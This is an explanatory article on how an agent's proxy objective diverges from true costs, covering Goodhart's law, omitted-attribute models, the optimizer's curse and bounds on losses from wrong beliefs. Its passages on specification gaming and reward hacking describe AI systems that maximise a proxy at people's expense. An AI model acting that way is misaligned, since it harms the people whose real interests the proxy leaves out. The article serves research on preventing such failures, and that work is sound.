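# The gap between an agent's objective and the true costs of its environment under limited information

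## Objectives, true costs and what an agent can fail to know

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to increase some quantity, such as a company chasing revenue or a program trained on a score. That quantity can differ from what matters to the people the agent works for, often because whoever chose it did not know enough at the time. Researchers in AI safety, economics and animal behaviour have each encountered a version of the question of how large this gap gets and when it does harm.

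Traffic control gives a small example. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a city that finds it too costly to monitor speeds on every road, monitors only the highways, and thereby pushes congestion onto local streets. Suppose such a city hands its highway ramps to an automatic controller and tells it to maximise average highway speed. The controller can choose among four plans (the figures are invented):

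| Plan | Highway speed (km/h) | Average delay per trip, all roads (minutes) | How often the city's engineers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every ramp open | 45 | 20 | 50% |
| Hold cars briefly at busy ramps | 60 | 10 | 30% |
| Hold cars longer at every ramp | 70 | 12 | 18% |
| Close most ramps | 100 | 40 | 2% |

Highway speed is the *agent's objective*, the quantity the controller maximises. It is also a *proxy*, because it is meant to stand in for short trips. The *true objective* is what the city cares about, which is how long people's trips take across all roads, and the delay column gives the true cost of each plan. The city is the *designer*, the party that sets the agent's objective. A designer can also be a person, a company or, by analogy, natural selection, which shaped what animals want without anybody intending it.

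A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. This example has only one situation, so a policy is a choice of plan. A real controller's policy would also have to cover other situations, such as early Sunday morning. The controller closes most ramps because 100 is the highest number in its column, and the average trip then loses 40 minutes. Under the best available policy, it loses 10. The controller's *regret* is the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the policy it followed, which here is 30 minutes.

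The controller needs no notion of trip times for any of this. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian put the function that scores an agent outside both the agent and its environment. This function defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program may or may not contain a copy of it.

The last column gives the *base distribution*, the spread of actions the agent would take before any selection for its objective. It matters when we consider how strongly the controller optimises. Here the base distribution comes from imitating human engineers, and a controller that only imitated them would produce an average delay of 16 minutes. Suppose the controller instead draws several plans at random from this distribution and keeps the one that gives the highest highway speed. The number of draws roughly controls the *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly the agent's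 choices are selected for a high score on its objective.

| Plans drawn | Expected highway speed (km/h) | Expected delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 65 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 74 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 96 | 36.3 |

Speed keeps rising as the number of draws increases. Delay falls at first because, among the plans the engineers commonly used, a faster highway usually went with shorter trips. Delay then rises because more draws make the rare closure plan more likely to appear, and that plan is always selected when it does.

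The general observation behind this is Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (reprinted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*). The popular wording about measures and targets comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about British university audits in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997).

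### Three places where information can be missing

The closed ramps could have come about in quite different ways, depending on who lacked which piece of information, so blaming a badly chosen target doesn't fully explain them.

The designer may tell the agent too little about the costs. In the table's example, the city knows that local streets matter but has left them out because sensors on every street cost too much. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract, since both have to turn goals into terms that somebody can carry out and both lose some of the goals in doing so. The AI safety literature calls one result *specification gaming*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term for cases where flaws in the reward function or training data give a system incentives that conflict with its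 designers' wishes.

The agent may know too little about the world. For example, the controller may have the right objective, minimizing total delay on all roads, but a poor forecast of where drivers go when they find a ramp closed. It may then close the ramps because it wrongly predicts that the local streets will cope. An agent's forecasts can be poor because it learns from a limited sample of experience, or because it plans with a simplified model when the full one is too large to use.

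The people judging an agent may see too little of what it did. Suppose that instead of setting a numerical target, the city has a committee watch footage each week and grade the controller's work. If the cameras all point at the highway, the committee will give top marks for closing the ramps, even if its members care a great deal about local streets. Developers train many AI systems on human judgements in roughly this way, usually through a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how people would rate an output and serves as the agent's objective.

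These shortages can occur together, and the roles of designer and judge can overlap, since a designer who relies on ratings lets the judges fill in the objective. Distinguishing the shortages is still useful because their remedies differ. A better traffic forecast will not make a controller account for side streets if its objective omits them, and a longer list of goals is little help to a committee that cannot see whether the controller met them.

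The nine cases that follow differ in whether the designer conveys too little, the judge sees too little, or the agent knows too little. In several, the designer conveys too little by omitting costs, measuring value with error, or having too few bits for the description. Two others concern what an agent should do if it suspects this, either limiting its own optimisation or treating its stated reward only as evidence of the true objective. Language models trained against a learned reward inherit the gaps that the ratings left in the reward model, and human raters with a partial view are the clearest example of a judge who sees too little. In the two cases from biology, on evolved goals and on foraging, the agent knows too little about its world, and an objective that differs from the true one can partly compensate.

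### Bits, mutual information and KL divergence

We need a unit of information to say how much is "too little". A *bit* is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as the result of a fair coin flip. Three flips give three bits because they pick out one of eight equally likely sequences. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) explains the same idea in terms of elimination, where an observer gains one bit each time they rule out half of the remaining probability.

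A biased coin gives less information, because the observer could already guess the result. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, seeing a flip gives about 0.47 bits on average, and a coin with two heads gives none. This average is the coin's *entropy*, the uncertainty, in bits, that seeing the result removes.

*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a friend watches a fair coin land in the next room and always calls out the result correctly, the report carries one bit of information about the coin. A friend who guesses without looking provides no information. If the friend looks but misreports one flip in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits, so a ten per cent error rate destroys nearly half the information. If the true objective replaces the coin and the agent's objective replaces the report, mutual information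 measures how much information about what the designer wants has reached the agent.

*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in *nats*, with one bit equal to about 0.69 nats. Moving from a fair coin to one that lands heads three times in four gives a divergence of 0.19 bits, and moving from a fair coin to a two-headed one gives one bit. The measure is not symmetric. Moving from the two-headed coin to the fair one gives an infinite divergence, because the fair coin can land tails, which had zero probability before.

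*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that mutual information is itself a KL divergence, measured between how two quantities occur together and how they would occur together if they were independent. For the friend who errs one time in ten, this calculation gives the same 0.53 bits.

KL divergence also measures optimisation pressure on a scale that does not depend on how the agent selects plans. In the traffic example, keeping the fastest of three plans moves the controller about 0.5 bits away from the engineers' habits. Keeping the fastest of ten moves it 1.8 bits, and the fastest of a hundred 4.7 bits. A controller that always closes the ramps has moved 5.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 50, because the engineers closed them one time in fifty. The useful amount of pressure was around half a bit, and somewhat under two bits already left drivers worse off than plain imitation.

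### The right objective with wrong beliefs

To see how much a wrong objective adds to an agent's losses, we need to know how much the agent loses through ignorance when its objective is right. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak worked this out for an agent that optimises perfectly and is only mistaken about its world (*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, 2020).

The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every time step. Utility received t steps from now is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The maximum total discounted utility is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The agent's beliefs have error ε if, for any history and any next action, the probability the agent assigns to any event at the next step is within ε of the true probability. For example, someone who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of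 the time has an error of 0.1.

Take one fixed policy first and ask how badly the agent can misjudge it. Picture the future the agent expects and the future it gets as two films that start on the same frame. At each step they stay in agreement with probability at least 1−ε, so after t steps they still agree with probability at least (1−ε)^t. While they agree, so do the utilities. Once they part, the utilities can differ by at most 1. The expected utility at step t is thus off by no more than 1 − (1−ε)^t, and summing over all steps with discounting gives a largest possible misjudgement of

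1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε)).

An agent choosing among policies can be wrong at both ends. It may overrate the policy it picks by this amount and underrate the best policy by as much again, so the loss from acting on the wrong beliefs can be up to twice as large:

2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)).

| Belief error ε (γ = 0.9, maximum value 10) | Largest misjudgement of one policy | Bound on the loss from acting |
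|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.83 (8% of the maximum) | 1.65 (17%) |
| 0.1 | 4.74 (47%) | 9.47 (95%) |

An example in the proof by Tětek and colleagues comes close to these worst cases. In a lightly adapted version, a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks. A gentle button never breaks it, and a rough button breaks it with probability 2ε at each press. The agent believes that both buttons break it with probability ε. Each belief is off by only ε, but the agent has no reason to prefer the gentle button and may well press the rough one every time. With ε = 0.01, it then collects 8.47 out of a possible 10, a loss of 1.53 against the bound of 1.65. With ε = 0.1, it collects 3.57 and loses 6.43. Errors can do damage even when they are random rather than chosen to cause harm. The paper also constructs an environment where beliefs err up or down at random and the average loss stays within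 a factor of 16 of the bound.

For the misjudgement of a single policy, the formula cannot be improved. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived an equivalent expression and gave a pair of two-state worlds that meets it exactly. In reality, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the agent's model, that state has a probability ε per step of moving to another that gives no reward, which affects the agent's estimate in the same way as discounting the future more heavily. The older bound, the simulation lemma, adds a new error of ε at every step, even after the model and reality have already diverged. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it allows a misjudgement of 9, while the true limit is 4.74. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes this tightness to mean that further gains must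 come from how an agent learns its model rather than from better analysis.

The loss from ignorance alone is bounded, but this is not very reassuring, because with utilities between 0 and 1 no loss can exceed 1/(1−γ) anyway. At γ = 0.9, the formula exceeds this maximum, and so rules nothing out, once the error ε is above 1/9. At γ = 0.99, this happens at an error of about 1/100, because a more patient agent depends on its beliefs over a longer stretch of future. It is more useful that the loss shrinks steadily to zero as the beliefs improve. This requires no limit on how well the agent optimises, since the agent in the theorem already optimises perfectly.

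Tětek and colleagues focused mainly on agents that can rewrite their own policies, and here too mistaken beliefs do fairly little harm. An agent that optimises perfectly on slightly wrong beliefs keeps the same guarantee however often it rewrites itself. But if an agent chooses even slightly worse than optimally, its shortfall can grow exponentially with time until it reaches the maximum possible loss.

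They also proved a companion result for an agent with correct beliefs and a wrong utility function. If the function is off by at most ε on every history, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9, that is 2% of the maximum when ε is 0.01 and 20% when ε is 0.1. A slightly wrong objective is therefore safer in the worst case than slightly wrong beliefs, because errors in the utility function only add up from step to step, while an error in beliefs can put the agent on the wrong branch permanently.

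The theorem leaves room for Goodhart's law because its error bound must hold "for any history whatever". The four traffic plans show why this matters when both columns are put on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plan's true value as 1 − delay/40 and its score as speed/100. The score is then off by 0.05 for open ramps, 0.15 for brief holding and 0 for longer holding. Weighted by how often the engineers used each plan, the average error is 0.09, and anyone checking the proxy against past records would probably have called it a good one. For closed ramps, however, the score is 1 and the true value is 0. The theorem's ε must therefore be at least 1, which is too large to guarantee anything, and a controller selecting for highway speed will choose closed ramps.

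## An objective that leaves out some of the costs

The traffic controller closed the ramps because its score included highway speed but not delays on local streets. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a general model of this kind of omission and asked when it leaves people worse off than before the agent started running.

The model represents a state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. The true objective is a utility function that is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything is better if nothing else changes. Because resources are limited, a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. The cost function also rises with every attribute, so giving up some of one always frees resources for another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

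The designer can put only J of the L attributes into the agent's objective, because some are too hard to measure or nobody thinks to list them. This proxy is continuous, increases with each attribute it includes and doesn't depend on the others. It measures the included attributes exactly, since random error is a separate problem. The agent then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and its score approaches the highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the agent's path.

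### Ten hours of lessons

Suppose a school has ten lesson-hours a week to divide between maths (a hours) and music (b hours), and the true value of a timetable is ln a + ln b. The school uses a timetabling program whose objective is a alone. The initial timetable has two hours of maths and eight of music.

| Maths, a (the program's score) | Music, b | True utility, ln a + ln b | Change in true utility per hour moved to maths |
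|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | +0.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | −0.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | −0.89 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −9.90 |

The score rises with every row of the table. But true utility peaks at five hours each, falls back to its starting value by (8, 2), and is about zero when music gets six minutes a week.

The last column shows why moving time from music to maths helps at first and later does harm. A small shift gains 1/a per hour moved and loses 1/b. At the start maths is scarce, so the school gains 0.5 per hour and loses only 0.125. At (9, 1) it gains about 0.11 and loses 1. The program's objective gives one point per hour of maths at every stage, so it does not reflect this change.

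Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Each further unit of an attribute adds the same utility but uses up more of the 100 than the last. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each and a utility of 20. An agent that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. In their simulation, which started with high diversity and well-being, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell. It eventually dropped below its starting value whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

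### When the omission does harm

Their first theorem is that if the agent's path settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute and raise its score, so the state could not have been the highest-scoring one.

This alone need not be bad. If the school must teach at least three hours of music, the program stops at (7, 3), where true utility is 3.04, higher than at the start. If the minimum is five hours, the program finds the best possible timetable.

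Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a condition called compactness to guarantee harm. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be closed and bounded. Roughly, a change that goes far enough in any direction must end in a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. Their second theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for every proxy that omits an attribute and every u, true utility eventually falls to u or lower, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

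The proof that compactness leads to harm extends the argument about floors. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states worth at least u, some state has the highest proxy score. From that state, if the floor is low enough, the agent can reduce an attribute the proxy omits in order to increase one it includes. This raises the proxy score further, so the highest-scoring feasible states must be worth less than u. An agent that keeps raising its proxy score must therefore eventually leave the set of states worth at least u, whatever route it takes.

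Greater harm is possible only with a lower minimum for music. The school ends up below its starting utility of 2.77 only if the minimum is under two hours, below zero only if it is about six minutes or less, and below −5 only if it is under three seconds.

A simpler test for compactness uses each attribute's *sensitivity*, the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. This is (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), where U is true utility, C is the cost function and sᵢ is the attribute. Compactness holds if each sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as its attribute grows, if utility and cost are both sums of a separate term for each attribute, and if every unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources. In the school example, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b, and all three conditions hold for positive hours.

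Economists had already studied this pattern in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers who divide their attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If an unmeasurable task is essential, the best linear contract in their model is a fixed wage, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks, whereas the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does nothing without an objective.

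### Freezing everything else

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. For both, they also assume that utility and cost are smooth, that utility is concave, and that cost is convex. One remedy is to make the agent keep every attribute that the objective omits at its starting value. The objective is then the true utility function with those values filled in, so any gain in the agent's score is an equal gain in true utility.

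Freezing the attributes that the objective leaves out can prevent any improvement. In the school example, all ten hours are in use, so a program that must keep music at eight hours has to leave maths at two. An agent under this restriction can improve things only if some resources are unused or if the objective mentions at least two attributes that the agent can trade against each other.

The designer needs to know how people value the mentioned attributes when the others stay unchanged. The agent's task is harder because it has to avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to address this with general measures of impact. *Reachability* measures preserve the ability to reach certain states of the world, and *attainable utility* measures preserve the ability to achieve goals other than the agent's own. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), such measures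 apply only to relatively simple environments, such as grid worlds, largely because they require observable states.

### Revising the objective along the way

The other remedy is to let the designer step in at regular intervals. Each time, the designer looks at what has happened so far and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the agent off.

Even if the designer can intervene, an agent could destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute between two checks for a slightly higher score. The best result the designer can guarantee through intervention alone is no gain, by switching the agent off immediately. To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an *efficient* agent, one that changes the world no more than its score requires. Formally, no other feasible state may score at least as well while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less. For example,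 an efficient timetabling program may cut music, but only to make room for maths.

With such an agent, the designer should include in the proxy the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. Any gain in the proxy near the current state is then a gain in true utility. The designer can repeat this at each new state, as long as the agent does not move too far between checks.

At (2, 8) the sensitivities are 0.5 for maths and 0.125 for music, so maths is the right subject to mention. Any shift of less than six hours then leaves the school better off. At (4, 6) the safe shift is less than two hours, and at (5, 5) it is zero. The designer therefore has to check more often as the timetable improves. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest, found it interesting that the frequency of revision matters even when the agent's changes are reversible.

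Combining the two remedies is sure to reach the best state, though neither is sure to do so alone. At each step, the objective includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others fixed. Suppose the school divides twelve hours among three subjects, with one hour of maths, four of drama and seven of music, and its utility is the sum of the logarithms of those hours. The program would keep drama at four hours and trade music for maths until each also had four. This single step raises utility from 3.33 to 4.16, the highest possible value. With more attributes the process takes more steps, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it converges to the optimum.

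The combination requires the designer to know the sensitivity of every attribute in every state the agent passes through. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this means measuring true utility, and that people use proxies because they cannot measure it. He suggests a weaker rule for a designer who can tell only whether things are getting better or worse overall. The designer lets the agent optimise, stops it when things get worse and then looks for a better proxy. In the school example, the designer would stop the program soon after (5, 5). The rule does not guarantee an improvement, since things may get worse from the first step, and it works poorly if the damage appears late or has other causes. It also depends on the agent letting people switch it off.

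*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a practical way to revise an objective, called Preference-Based Reward Repair. A person writes a proxy reward function, and the method corrects it using people's preferences between examples of behaviour. It is meant to restore near-optimal behaviour with a few targeted corrections. This requires people to recognise worse behaviour when they see it, which is easier than knowing sensitivities, but the method still fails for harms that the examples do not reveal.

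### Which assumptions matter most

Compactness is a poor guide to whether an agent will leave people worse off, because much depends on the floors. In an example from Neth, people care about happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither attribute is below its floor of zero. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0). Compactness holds whether the agent starts at (3, 3), in which case utility drops from 6 to 4.25, or at (2, 2), in which case it rises slightly from 4.

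It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though such a limit does not prevent the harm. Suppose the value of a timetable is the product ab instead of ln a + ln b. The ranking of timetables is unchanged, so the school still does best at (5, 5) and is still worse off than at the start once music drops below two hours. Only the claim that things can get arbitrarily bad no longer holds, because the product cannot go below zero.

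Neth replaces compactness with conditions about balance. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps some unmentioned attribute above its floor. When it holds, an agent that drives all the unmentioned attributes to their floors misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. When it holds, the agent eventually makes things worse than they were. For the school, Minimal Balance holds if the required minimum of music is under five hours, and Actual Balance holds if it is under two. Given the theorem about floors, Actual Balance comes close to restating the conclusion, but designers can still use it to ask how low the things they left out could go, and whether anything the agent gained would make up for it.

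These conditions don't determine how soon the harm begins. The school gains from the first three hours the program moves, and a slow program might take years to move them.

The harm also depends on diminishing returns or rising costs. Neth gives a case with neither, where true utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. A unit of y is always worth twice the unit of x it displaces, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility, wherever the floors are.

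*Slack resources* delay the harm. If the school starts with two hours of maths, three of music and five unused, an efficient program can fill the unused hours with maths and raise utility from 1.79 to 3.04 without touching music. More maths would still raise its score, so it then starts cutting music. It would have no reason to cut music if its objective stopped rising at, say, six hours of maths, but the model assumes a proxy that always increases.

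*Complementary attributes* can help if the complementarity lies in production, but not if it lies only in what people value. If a timetable is worth only as much as its scarcer subject, its value still peaks at five hours each and falls below its starting level when music drops under two hours. But suppose the same teachers cover both subjects, and the school can keep them only if it offers at least one hour of music for every three of maths. The program then stops at 7.5 hours of maths and 2.5 of music, where utility is 2.93, higher than at the start. The model excludes such cases by assuming that giving up an attribute always frees resources. Holmstrom and Milgrom found a similar difference in employment. Rewarding the measured task is more worthwhile when work on it makes the unmeasured task easier for the worker than when the two tasks compete for attention.

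Another strong assumption is that the agent doesn't care at all about what its objective omits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to an AI agent that partly shares the true objective. A fraction λ of its motivation comes from the evaluation and the rest from what people value. If the evaluation gives maths its true weight and ignores music, the timetabling program maximises ln a + (1 − λ) ln b. With λ = 0.5, it chooses about 6.7 hours of maths and 3.3 of music, for a utility of 3.10. This is a little below the best value, 3.22, and well above the starting value. The school ends up worse off than it began only if λ exceeds 0.75.

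Wang and Huang prove that an agent of this kind always falls short of the best allocation when the evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality, a distortion they call inevitable. They add that correlations between measured and unmeasured qualities reduce the distortion but don't remove it. Falling short of the best allocation is a much weaker result than leaving people worse off than before, and the loss can be small.

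They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each interacting pair of tools adds something to check. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of dimensions it covers shrinks towards zero. The count is plausible, but it does not show how much harm follows, since many of the unchecked interactions may matter very little.

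Adding the missing attributes to the objective does not fully solve the problem either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that rise with every attribute people value but may trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that reward both are still maximized by giving up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

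Their theorem covers any bounded set of feasible states and concerns those where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If one of these states is worth η or less to people, then some proxy that counts every attribute will lead a strong enough optimiser to an outcome worth no more than η. Otherwise, no such proxy exists. In the school, a program that maximises 99 ln a + ln b counts both subjects and still ends at (9.9, 0.1). Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows only that bad proxies exist, and that it gives no estimate of how likely a designer is to end up with one. The school has a good deal of room for error, since a program that counts the logarithms of both subjects leaves it no worse off than at the start if the weight on music is between a quarter of and four times the weight on maths.

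## An objective measured with error

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy covered only some of what people value but measured that part exactly. An objective can also cover everything that matters but measure it with error. For example, a foundation might fund whichever research proposal gets the highest score from reviewers. Each score is S = V + X, where V is the proposal's true value and X is an error that averages zero.

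### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the foundation receives 100 proposals, each with a true value of 0, and the errors in their scores follow a standard normal curve. The highest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the winning proposal looks, on average, about 2.5 better than it is. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three proposals and about 2 with thirty. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It occurs even when reviewers are unbiased, because choosing the highest score favours proposals they happened to overrate.

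The foundation's regret is zero here because no other proposal was worth more. Its only error is in the forecast, which matters if it would otherwise have spent the money on something else.

The disappointment shrinks when the proposals' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When it is three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case because of a mistake in the simulation.

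### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the foundation believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Say that true values across proposals follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance τ², and that the errors are independent of them and have variance σ². The probability density of a true value v, given a score s, is then proportional to

exp(−(v − μ)²/2τ²) × exp(−(s − v)²/2σ²).

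The left factor is how common the value v is, and the right factor is how common the error s − v is. Their product is another normal curve, with mean

μ + (s − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The foundation should therefore move every score towards the average, keeping only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the original distance. If all proposals are equally good, τ² is zero, so every score moves all the way to the average and the foundation correctly expects 0 from the winner.

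Let μ = 0 and τ² = 1. If the errors have the same variance as the true values, a proposal that scores m has an expected true value of m/2. If the error variance is nine times as large, the expected true value is m/10. With equal variances, the best of 100 proposals scores about 3.5 and has an expected true value of about 1.8. With the larger error variance, it scores about 7.9 and has an expected true value of about 0.8.

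Even the noisier scores are useful, and adding more proposals still helps. The highest-scoring of 10,000 proposals has an expected true value of 2.7 with equal variances and 1.2 with the larger error. The gains come slowly because the expected maximum of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n).

Shrinkage removes the disappointment by making the estimates right on average across all proposals with a given score. The raw scores are right on average across all proposals with a given true value, but this doesn't prevent disappointment because the foundation chooses by score and never sees true values.

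If every score has the same error variance, shrinkage lowers the forecast without changing which proposal wins. Shrinkage can change the winner when some scores are less reliable than others. A score of 4 with an error variance of 9 has an expected value of 0.4, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5.

The agent has to know how uncertain its estimates are and how widely the true values vary. Smith and Winkler state this condition in a passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If the foundation believes that τ² is 4 when it is 1, with an error variance of 1, it keeps 80% of each score instead of half. It then expects 2.8 from the best of 100 proposals and gets 1.8. Having two reviewers score each proposal separately would help it estimate the variances, because independent errors don't make scores agree. If the reviewers share a blind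 spot, though, the foundation will mistake their shared error for variation in true value.

### When extreme errors are common

If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the expected true value is the same fraction of the score at every score. Other kinds of error can give very different results. Suppose half the proposals would succeed, with a value of 1, and half would fail, with a value of 0. To score 10, a failing proposal needs an error of 10 and a successful one needs an error of 9. How much the foundation can learn from a score of 10 therefore depends on how much more common errors of 9 are than errors of 10.

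The table compares three error distributions, all with mean 0 and variance 1. The Laplace density falls by a constant factor for each unit of distance from zero. The heavy-tailed density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)².

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
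| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Under the normal curve, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as common as an error of 10, so a score of 10 almost guarantees success. Under the Laplace curve, an error of 9 is only four times as common, and this ratio is the same at every high score. Under the heavy-tailed curve, it is only 1.5 times as common. A very high score is then almost all error, whether the proposal is good or bad, and the foundation does little better than choosing at random.

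A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In this example, errors above 5 occur about once in 600 proposals, compared with once in 3.5 million under the normal curve.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the pattern in the table holds generally when true values have upper and lower limits and errors are independent. As selection gets stricter, the true value of the selected option approaches its maximum under normal errors, levels off under Laplace errors, and returns to the average without selection under heavy-tailed errors. This return may appear only under very strict selection. In the paper's simulations, which kept the best of up to 512 options, errors with very heavy tails always produced a downturn. Errors from a Student t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which has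 milder heavy tails, produced none, although the theory predicts an eventual downturn.

### Weak, strong and benign forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked whether a higher score still goes with a higher true value among options that score above some threshold. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation falls to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that further optimisation is harmful.

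In their example of the weak law, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution. An exponential error that exceeds a given size exceeds it by the same amount on average, whatever that size is. So once the threshold passes 1, raising it further doesn't change the expected true value. If the errors average 0.1, the expected true value stays at 0.90.

The strong law appears when the errors follow a power law instead. If the error density falls as 1/x⁴, errors above any given size average 1.5 times that size. Among proposals that score above 10, those with a true value of 0 have errors above 10, which average 15, so they score 15 on average. Those with a true value of 1 have errors above 9, which average 13.5, so they score 14.5 on average. Within this group, the worse proposals therefore score higher on average. As the threshold rises, the expected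 true value of the selected proposals peaks and then falls back to the average of all proposals. Strict selection thus loses the earlier gains but leaves the foundation no worse off than choosing at random.

It matters whether the error or the true value has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if both follow power laws and the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between measured and true values among the top scorers approaches 1.

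They also warn, based on the power-law case, that selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half of all candidates, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. As a general rule this is far too cautious. With independent normal errors, the expected true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Even in their own example with power laws for both value and error, harm began only around the top one in four million, while following the formula would have meant stopping at one in 256.

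All these results assume that errors are independent of true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which errors depend on true values. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but their tails are heavier where the true value is lower. In this case, stricter selection drives the expected true value down without limit.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied dependent errors in more detail and redefined the forms of the law by what happens to the expected true value.

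| Form | Correlation among top scorers | Expected true value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

Under these definitions, the foundation's power-law errors produce only the weak form, because the expected true value returns to the average rather than falling to its minimum.

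For normal curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi let the true value have variance a, the error variance b and the two together covariance c. Options selected for scoring above a high threshold m then have an expected true value of about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

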